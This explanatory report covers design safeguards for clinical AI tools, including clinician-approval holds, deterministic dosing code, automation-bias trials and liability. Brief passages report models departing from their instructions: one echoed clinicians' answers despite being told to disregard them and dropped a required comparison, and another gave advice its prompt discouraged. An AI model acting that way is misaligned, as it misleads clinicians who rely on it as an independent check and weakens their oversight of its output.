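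The comparison probably understates the clinicians' ability. They had no training in this way of working, and physicians in particular are used to discussing a diagnosis as they go. The researchers, all Alphabet employees, warn against reading the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

### What the physician's review added

The physicians' edits did not reliably improve AMIE's work. They made the diagnosis better in about 7% of scenarios and worse in about 22%. In 43% of cases, the independent raters thought the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately. Some of the decline may be statistical, because a strong first draft has more room to get worse than better. The physicians and raters may also have had different ideas of what makes a good note.

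A hold therefore ensures that a clinician approves the advice, but it doesn't necessarily improve the advice. It can still stop an occasional dangerous mistake. In one case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gall bladder less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details.

Review also takes a clinician's time on every case, including the easy ones. Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation took physicians in an earlier study. But reviewers found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

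The patient also has to wait for the review, which may be acceptable for a rash but not for a suspected heart attack. Some reviewers wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. A system that holds advice for review needs a separate, immediate route for emergencies, with a fixed message that is sent without waiting for a reviewer.

### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested another version of AMIE with 100 adults before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but none had to. Physicians commented to the patient three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care and once to correct the date of an operation.

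There were no stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group. Its patients were at fairly low risk because clinic staff had screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

The study did not test the hold, because AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses before they saw their clinician. But it shows why a hold may be necessary. The researchers sent each clinician the transcript and a summary before the appointment, yet in 16 of the 60 survey responses, clinicians reported having no chance to review either. A hold would at least have required someone to open the case and act on it.

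In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced a larger trial in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial, conducted with the US healthcare provider Included Health, will compare Google's AI with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing.

Clinicians already read a tool's output before acting on it, so having the software hold output for approval matters mainly when the tool sends that output to patients or other systems. The antibiotic tool is not connected to the prescribing system and sends nothing to patients. If its maker added a feature that drafts messages to patients, the software should hold each message until the GP approves it.

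### Code that calculates the dose

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps patients adjust their insulin by giving them instructions based on a treatment plan their healthcare provider has specified. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 for medication management in patients aged 18 and over with diagnosed type 2 diabetes (FDA, 2025). Patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

The clinician sets up the plan on a website, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. The clinician also sets safety instructions for high or low glucose and related symptoms. Patients then type, speak or chat to report their glucose, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken. The app can also receive glucose readings directly from a meter or continuous monitor.

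Software calculates the next dose from these data and the clinician's rules. It cannot change the dose by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated reductions trigger a clinician review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Provided the code is correct, it will apply the 20% limit every time, which no instruction in a prompt could guarantee.

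### The evidence behind UpDoc's clearance

UpDoc did no clinical testing for the clearance. FDA judged the app substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator already on the market. The main differences were that UpDoc let patients enter data by voice or chat, accounted for symptoms, and could lock.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable" and describes only software documentation and usability studies as evidence. The usability studies included clinicians responsible for diabetes care and adults with type 2 diabetes who had varying experience with technology and with managing the disease. FDA concluded that both groups could use the app without mistakes that would compromise safety or treatment. The summary does not report the number of participants or their error rates.

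This evidence suits a dose calculator, because engineers can check its arithmetic without a trial. The evidence does not show whether patients' glucose improves or how often the app records a spoken number incorrectly in daily use. A randomised trial at Stanford tested a voice-based insulin tool in 2021 and 2022, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces UpDoc back to it. FDA's clearance did not rely on that trial.

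### Changes that FDA approved in advance

UpDoc's predetermined change control plan covers five categories of change:

- default settings and clinical definitions, such as the usual target range or the list of symptoms that suggest low glucose
- newly approved insulins
- extra dosing features, such as adjusting for carbohydrates in a meal
- changes to the interface, including languages such as Spanish and Mandarin
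- new ways to enter data.

FDA's decision summary refers to six categories but lists only these five, and the company's own summary also gives five.

Every change must keep the insulin dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged. Automated tests must pass 100% of the time. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. If a change falls outside the plan, the company must assess whether it needs a new submission to the FDA.

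A 100% pass rate is realistic for arithmetic, since the same input always gives the same dose, but it would be much harder to guarantee for a conversation in Mandarin about how someone feels. Adding carbohydrate counting also seems like a substantial change under a plan that forbids altering the core decision-making, although the company's summary limits such features to the dosing logic that FDA has already cleared.

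None of the five categories explicitly covers replacing the model that handles the conversation. This gap matters to any maker hoping to copy the plan, because a new model could interpret patients' words differently even if the dosing code stayed the same.

### Whether UpDoc uses a language model

FDA's documents list a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a separate "Clinical Service", but do not call the conversation service an LLM. That description comes from the company. The McGuireWoods law firm's alert *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 as the first for medical software with patient-facing LLMs. Another law firm, Steptoe, describes a deterministic dosing algorithm with a language model handling the conversation.

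After FDA published its August discussion paper, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. This is hard to reconcile with the company's account. FDA may classify UpDoc by its dosing code, or the version it reviewed may not have used an LLM. Innolitics also thought the announcement might refer to a newer clearance that was not yet public.

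UpDoc is good evidence that FDA will accept a conversational interface around a deterministic calculator, but weaker evidence that FDA has examined an LLM as that interface.

### Errors in the data passed to the code

Deterministic code gives the wrong dose if it receives the wrong data. Innolitics argues that when code calculates an insulin dose, the main danger is that the model will fail to extract the right facts and pass them to the code, rather than that it will invent a dose.

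Suppose a patient taking 20 units of insulin says that her glucose is "one fifteen", and the conversation service records 150 instead of 115. Her target range is 80 to 130, so she needs no dose change, but the code will classify the reading as high. A check for impossible values would not catch the error, because 150 is a plausible reading.

The 20% limit would keep the first wrong increase from raising her dose above 24 units, from 20. But if the mistake were repeated, three increases would take her to about 35 units (20 × 1.2³), unless the clinician's maximum dose or a correctly recorded low reading stopped them first. This could happen within a week, because the app can allow increases three days apart.

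Symptoms are harder to record than numbers, and the lock is completely reliable only for symptoms that the conversation service records. If a patient mentions feeling "a bit wobbly" and the service does not record it as a possible sign of low glucose, the remark will not trigger the lock.

There are several ways to reduce these errors:

- Take readings directly from the meter or laboratory where possible.
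- Read each value back to the patient and ask for confirmation.
- Ask about dangerous symptoms with fixed yes-or-no questions.
- Display the calculated dose directly, so that the model has no chance to misstate it.

The developer should also measure extraction errors separately, using recordings of people with different accents and ways of speaking. A test that starts with correctly entered numbers would check only the calculation and miss these errors.

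### What each design costs

| Design | Works best for | Main costs | Failure to test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | Limits on wording, such as a ban on directive output | Delay and blocked replies that were sound | Errors that both models make |
| Hold for approval | Advice that leaves the tool | Clinicians' time on every case and a wait for the patient | Approval without a proper review |
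| Deterministic code | Calculations and fixed limits | Narrow use and rules that someone must maintain | Wrong or missing data |

UpDoc gains reliability by limiting what it can do. It offers 14 insulin products and follows rules that a clinician has chosen. It cannot work out whether a patient would do better on a different class of drug. The lock may also be inconvenient. Read literally, FDA's description suggests that the app could lock after a patient reported a sore throat if the plan did not mention that symptom.

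Strict designs also leave the rest of the conversation uncontrolled. Code that calculates every insulin dose correctly does not prevent a model from giving bad advice about another medicine. A developer could use a second model to check for such advice, as in AMIE, which combined a checker with a physician's approval.

### Choosing a design

One of the two main considerations is how much harm a single failure could do. A run of 300 tests without a failure can rule out only failure rates above roughly one in every 100 relevant questions. If the maker would not accept a rate that high, a prompt instruction is unlikely to be enough.

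A limit built into software should also be one that someone can state exactly, including its exceptions, using data that the software reliably has. "Do not increase the dose by more than 20%" is exact, unlike "Do not alarm the patient unnecessarily."

| | Exact limit | Limit that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Deterministic code | Hold for a clinician's approval, or exclude the use |
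| **Minor harm** | Code if it is cheap to write, otherwise an instruction | An instruction, plus a second model if tests find too many failures |

For the antibiotic tool, the ban on calculating doses belongs in the top left of the table. A wrong dose could do serious harm, and the dose check described earlier can enforce the ban. Enforcing the ban on telling the prescriber what to do takes judgement, but a single lapse would probably do little harm if the GP can see the evidence. A prompt instruction would be a reasonable start, and a second model could be added if tests showed frequent lapses.

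Suspected sepsis is dangerous and hard to define. Holding the reply for another clinician would take time the patient may not have. The maker should therefore exclude suspected sepsis from the intended use and enforce the exclusion with a confirmation step like the one suggested earlier. If the GP cannot rule out sepsis, the software should show a fixed message directing them to the emergency pathway.

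The kidney-function limit for nitrofurantoin has an exception for some resistant infections, so a rule that blocked the drug whenever the eGFR was below 45 would block it even when the exception applied. The record may not show whether an infection is resistant, so code should compare the eGFR with both limits, 45 and 30, display the matching guidance and leave the GP to judge whether the exception applies.

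## Do clinicians keep deciding for themselves when a tool is only meant to support them?

Some US hospitals use software that checks brain scans for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. The software flags suspicious scans so that a doctor reads them sooner. It does not diagnose, and a doctor still has to read the scans it doesn't flag.

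In April 2022 FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, because information from real-world use suggested that some of them did not know the software's intended use. FDA warned them against treating an unflagged scan as clear, because the software cannot rule out a blockage, and added that some products cover only certain arteries. Misunderstanding either point could delay or prevent a diagnosis. FDA considered injury or death possible but gave no count of actual cases. In July 2023 it added a study of the software's real-world performance to the letter and left its advice unchanged.

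### Why the stroke software's labels were not enough

The FDA's explanation is that providers may not have known the intended use. This is plausible, since a doctor may never read the labelling of a product the hospital bought and is unlikely to look it up while treating a stroke. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient under time pressure.

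BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software used for patients* points out that clinicians remain free to use medical products outside the labelled indication.

The output adds to the problem because a missing flag can mean that the arteries are clear, that the software missed a blockage, or that it never assessed the affected artery. Each unflagged scan could carry a line listing the arteries the software did not assess, so that the doctor sees the limit when making the decision. The antibiotic tool needs something similar if it ever shows nothing when it finds no problem, because a GP could assume it had checked everything.

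### How far wrong advice lowers doctors' accuracy

The stroke software is not an LLM, and the letter does not measure how often doctors over-relied on it. Researchers have since measured over-reliance on LLMs by inserting errors into the advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could use conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

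| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap in the other three was about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

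The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether a tool that is sometimes wrong is worse than no tool. It also made half the recommendations wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate. Rarer errors would do less damage overall but would also give doctors less reason to stay alert.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following a tool's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

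Those radiologists saw only a suggested category, whereas an LLM can also give reasons, which might expose a mistake or make it more persuasive. According to the review, fluent, assured text plausibly makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. DHInsights reports on an experiment with images of skin lesions in which adding explanations to an AI's prediction sometimes did more harm than good, and confident text easily swayed laypeople. This is another reason for the antibiotic tool to show the GP the eGFR and the guidance instead of a longer argument.

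### Whether the clinician or the model should go first

A natural remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 customised only through its system prompt.

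In the clinician-first group, physicians wrote their answers using conventional resources, pasted them into the system with the case, and could revise them after reading the model's analysis. In the model-first group, they read the model's analysis before answering. The system was also meant to compare the two sets of answers and criticise both.

| | Model first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82%, up from 75% before seeing the model's analysis |
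| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses | 3% of sampled cases | 48% of sampled cases |

The three-point difference in overall score could easily be due to chance. But the model-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

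Anchoring on the model usually helped in this study because nobody planted errors and the model alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it. But it hurt performance in the Pakistani trial, where half the advice given to one group was wrong. Which order is better therefore depends on how accurate the model is at the particular task, and a maker may not know its accuracy for every kind of patient.

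When clinicians gave their assessment first, they also influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases (last row of the table), the model repeated the clinician's ideas far more often once it had seen them, even though Everett and colleagues had explicitly instructed it to disregard the clinician's input when making its own assessment. A GP who gets such a reply may take it as independent confirmation when the model has mostly copied the GP's own opinion.

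Software can prevent this more reliably than an instruction can. The antibiotic tool could ask the GP to enter the drug they have in mind, keep that entry out of the text it sends to the model, and then show the GP's choice beside the model's suggestion. Code could also produce the comparison. In the trial, the prompt told the model to write it, and the model left it out in 10% of the clinician-first cases.

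Another advantage of the clinician-first order is that it records what the clinician would have done alone. The researchers could therefore see that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physician read the model's analysis. A clinic that shows the model's answer first cannot make this comparison.

All of these cases were tidy written summaries. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence comes from static cases or structured tasks. The study tested suggestions that appeared during simulated consultations, while physicians were still gathering information, and also found a sign of over-reliance.

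### Alerts, ratings and required reasons

A tool can also alert clinicians only when it detects a possible error, as Penda's AI Consult does with its red alerts. The clinician still decides first, with no extra typing. But as in the stroke letter, clinicians may take the absence of an alert as approval.

Better experimental evidence supports showing clinicians how reliable each piece of advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs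 of different families.

The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. This counts against the earlier worry that a percentage would discourage clinicians from checking. But that worry was about a model's confidence in its own answer, and this percentage came from other models.

The trial may overstate the benefit in practice. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. In the oncology study, all nine models got some of the same questions wrong, and on questions like those, three more models might well turn the light green for a wrong answer. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it does not show which of them helped.

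None of these trials tested whether clinicians choose better when they must give a reason for accepting advice. A study in Nigeria suggests that it matters whether such a rule applies to accepting advice or rejecting it. Health workers there had to write an explanation whenever they reported an error by the LLM. They reported errors in only 0.5% of visits, though 56% of them agreed in an exit survey that the LLM had contained errors. If rejecting advice takes more typing than accepting it, tired clinicians will tend to accept it. A maker who wants written reasons should require them for acceptance too, but perhaps only for high-risk decisions, because people who are asked too often soon learn to just type "agree".

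### Health workers and physicians in Nigeria

That study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), is unusually informative because it checked the advice against real patients. It took place at two private outpatient clinics in Kano from January to May 2025. The 21 health workers had three-year diplomas in community health. People with this training are sometimes the main source of care in understaffed Nigerian clinics.

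Each of the 660 patients went through the same steps:

1. A health worker examined the patient and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment.
2. An LLM commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Researchers offered extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
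5. The physician, now with all the test results, judged the draft and the revised plan without being told which was which.

No patient received treatment based on the LLM's advice. Because of an error in the record software, physicians initially always saw the draft first, so the ratings below come from 450 later patients for whom the order was random.

After receiving the LLM's advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. They reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, but the physicians saw much less improvement.

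| Physicians' judgement | Draft plans | Change after LLM feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment not fully appropriate | 64.2% | No clear change |
| Diagnosis missing | 42.6% | None |
| Medicine missing | 38.3% | Down 2.5 points |
| Care instructions missing | 41.1% | Down 2.2 points |
| Incorrect or unnecessary medicine | 20.8% | No clear change |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | Up 2.2 |

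For about half the patients, the physicians thought the two plans would do equal harm. For the rest, they preferred the draft almost as often as the revision.

Laboratory results were no more encouraging. The revised plans included 30 fewer malaria tests, most of which would have been negative, in a season when malaria was rare. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. In one case the LLM advised a health worker to start treatment only if a malaria test was positive. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug, though the patient did turn out to have a positive result.

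The physicians were an imperfect standard too. Extra tests or physician-ordered tests showed anaemia in 49 patients. The physicians tested four of them, while the draft plans would have led to tests for four and the revised plans for five.

### Why other reviewers liked the revised plans

Academic doctors reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, chosen because the physicians had judged the draft very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two versions. The academics found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the same patients found no significant improvement.

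The disagreement was mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the physicians may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. In the Kenyan studies, too, reviewers of written records saw clearer benefits than measures of patients' health showed.

The prompt included an instruction to address high blood pressure only when there were signs of severe heart disease, because it was a low priority for these clinics. Yet the sample reply that Abaluck and colleagues publish with the prompt opens with advice to the health worker to recheck and manage a reading of 163/107. The advice is defensible because the patient was about to receive naproxen, which can raise blood pressure, but it goes against the instruction. If other replies did the same, some of the benefit that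 the academics saw came from advice the prompt was meant to discourage.

The prompt also instructed the model to be brief and to begin its replies with two or three short sentences. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and 44% of the health workers found its replies too long.

### Could the health workers tell good advice from bad?

The researchers used GPT-5 to classify whether each suggested change would bring the plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The health workers followed only 34% of all suggestions.

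Dividing the number of suggestions they followed by the number they received shows how selective they were.

| Type of suggestion | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Other advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |

Overall, the clinicians were almost as likely to follow an unhelpful suggestion as a helpful one. They were better at judging prescriptions and other advice, but barely distinguished useful tests from useless ones. An unnecessary test may have seemed harmless to them. The tool's maker could remove test suggestions, or use code to limit them to patients who meet the clinic's criteria.

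Missing information explains only part of the problem. The model's suggestions about tests improved when the researchers gave it the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

These results may not carry over to more highly trained clinicians. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so many cases were beyond their usual work. They also knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, which may have made them more willing to try a suggestion. The measure also treats the physician's plan as correct, though the anaemia results show that the plan was sometimes wrong.

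### When clinicians stop using the tool

Clinicians can also stay independent by ignoring the tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a pilot of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several LLMs, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The paper reports that the department integrated the tool safely but clinicians used it steadily less over four weeks.

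Declining use makes the safety result harder to interpret, because a tool that clinicians rarely open has few chances to do harm. It also limits how much the tool can help. Reporting one average for a whole pilot would hide both problems, so weekly figures are better.

A fall in use can be sensible if clinicians have learned which questions the tool answers well. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, a pilot survey, may show this pattern. The median number of prompts per working day fell from 2.0 to 1.5, while the share of respondents who used the model daily barely changed, from 90% to 88%. But this is weak evidence because only 20 clinicians answered the first survey and 17 the last.

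Clinicians can also read the advice and give it too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a presentation by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model did better than 78% of them by one standard measure, but showing them its output did not improve their average performance because they gave it less weight than it deserved.

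Radiologists and the model together performed best when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident, and uncertain advice from the model made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed showing AI assistance only when the clinician is unsure. This is attractive for imaging models with well-calibrated probabilities but suits LLMs less well, since they were often highly confident in dangerous errors in the radiology tests described earlier. A maker could still take the clinician's uncertainty into account by having the antibiotic tool answer only when a GP asks, but this would not help a GP who is confidently wrong.

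Over-reliance and neglect can occur in the same clinic. The Nigerian health workers ignored 63% of the suggestions that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's and followed 34% of those that would have moved their plans further away. Pushing them to follow more advice, or less, would have reduced one problem and worsened the other.

### Loss of skill

A tool's maker relies on clinicians to notice its mistakes, but long-term use could weaken the skills they need to do that. The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. Before their centres introduced an AI detection system, experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

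That study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also involved spotting something on a moving image, while an LLM mostly affects how a clinician reasons about a case. The study gives reason to worry about loss of skill, but little evidence of how large the loss would be with an LLM.

Most of the evidence on LLMs comes from clinicians' own reports. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training as GPs in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Fourteen said that the decision stayed with the doctor. One explained, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

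Three of the trainees admitted that the AI had strongly influenced them, or nearly had. Seven thought GPs were especially easy to influence because they often work without a colleague to consult. One trainee said that in hospital you call the senior physician, but alone in a practice you are more inclined to ask AI. Another pointed out that noticing a mistake requires "a certain amount of knowledge".

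Trainees may therefore be at greater risk than experienced doctors. An experienced doctor can lose a skill through lack of practice, but a trainee who always asks the model first may never acquire it. That could leave the trainee more easily misled by the tool, since inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment were much worse at resisting wrong suggestions. No study has yet shown that using LLMs prevents trainees from acquiring skills. A training practice could reduce the risk with little effort by having trainees write down their own diagnosis first, and it could occasionally test them on cases without the tool.

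Most of these trainees used ChatGPT or the AI in Amboss, a medical reference service, mainly through free apps on their own devices. An intended-use statement, however carefully worded, has no effect on doctors using a product it doesn't cover.

### Who should answer for errors?

If clinicians miss many of a tool's mistakes, it seems unfair to hold them solely responsible for catching those mistakes. Vaidya reported that the provider groups described earlier, in their comments to FDA, wanted developers held responsible.

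The evidence supports the argument that developers are best equipped to evaluate a tool. A clinician sees one case at a time. Suppose a GP asks the antibiotic tool five questions a day and 1% of its answers contain a serious error. The GP would see about one such error a month, and would have to recognise it to learn from it. If an update doubled the rate to 2%, the GP could hardly distinguish the increase from chance. The developer could detect it before releasing the update by testing the tool on enough cases.

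Wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had completed 20 hours of training. In Agweyu and colleagues' review of AI Consult's first version, 58% of the harmful recommendations reached the clinician's final notes. Some of those may have matched what the clinician already planned, in which case the tool failed to correct a mistake rather than causing one. The same review found 118 visits in which a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final notes, so clinicians also gained from the advice.

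Model developers divide the responsibility differently. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms rely on a professional's involvement, which is sound in one respect, because the clinician can examine the patient and the developer cannot. In Nigeria, the model's suggestions about tests improved when it received a physician's observations. The developer also cannot be blamed if the model advises confirming malaria with a test and the health worker then deletes the test.

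The right to review a tool's advice is of little use to clinicians who have no practical way to check it. A GP can compare an eGFR with a limit on the screen in seconds, but it is hard for anyone to notice that a reply has left out the best drug unless they had already thought of it. A contract that requires review does not make such an omission easier to notice.

Industry's other main defence is the intended use. If the label says that triage software only prioritises scans, the maker can argue that it should not be held responsible for a hospital that uses the software to rule out strokes. That argument is fair when nobody could have expected the misuse, but weaker once the maker knows about it and could reduce it by changing the screen. In the stroke case, FDA addressed its recommendations to providers but also worked with manufacturers to make sure users were informed. Even the U.S. Chamber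 of Commerce agrees that adding a "talk to your doctor" line does not make advice less directive.

It is better to divide responsibility according to who could realistically have caught the error. The table applies this proposal to the antibiotic tool, but it is not a statement of the law.

| Error | Could the GP catch it? | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply misquotes a limit shown on the screen | Yes, with a quick check | The developer, because code can catch it every time; the GP shares responsibility |
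| The reply leaves out a suitable drug | Only by already knowing of it | The developer |
| A model update makes advice worse | Rarely | The developer |
| The patient mentions an allergy that is not in the record | Yes | The GP |
| The GP uses the tool for a child | Yes, if the screen states the exclusion | The GP, and the developer if code could have blocked it |
| The practice allows no time to read the guidance | No | The practice |

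The last row matters because both sides of the dispute tend to leave out the employer. A clinic decides how long appointments last, whether to train staff, and whether to rank clinicians by how many alerts they act on. Developers, and often individual clinicians, have no control over these decisions.

The FDA can require makers to test and monitor their devices, but it does not regulate how doctors practise, and US patients who sue for negligence generally do so under state law. Its device requirements also do not apply to exempt tools, which are exempt on the assumption that clinicians can check their output.
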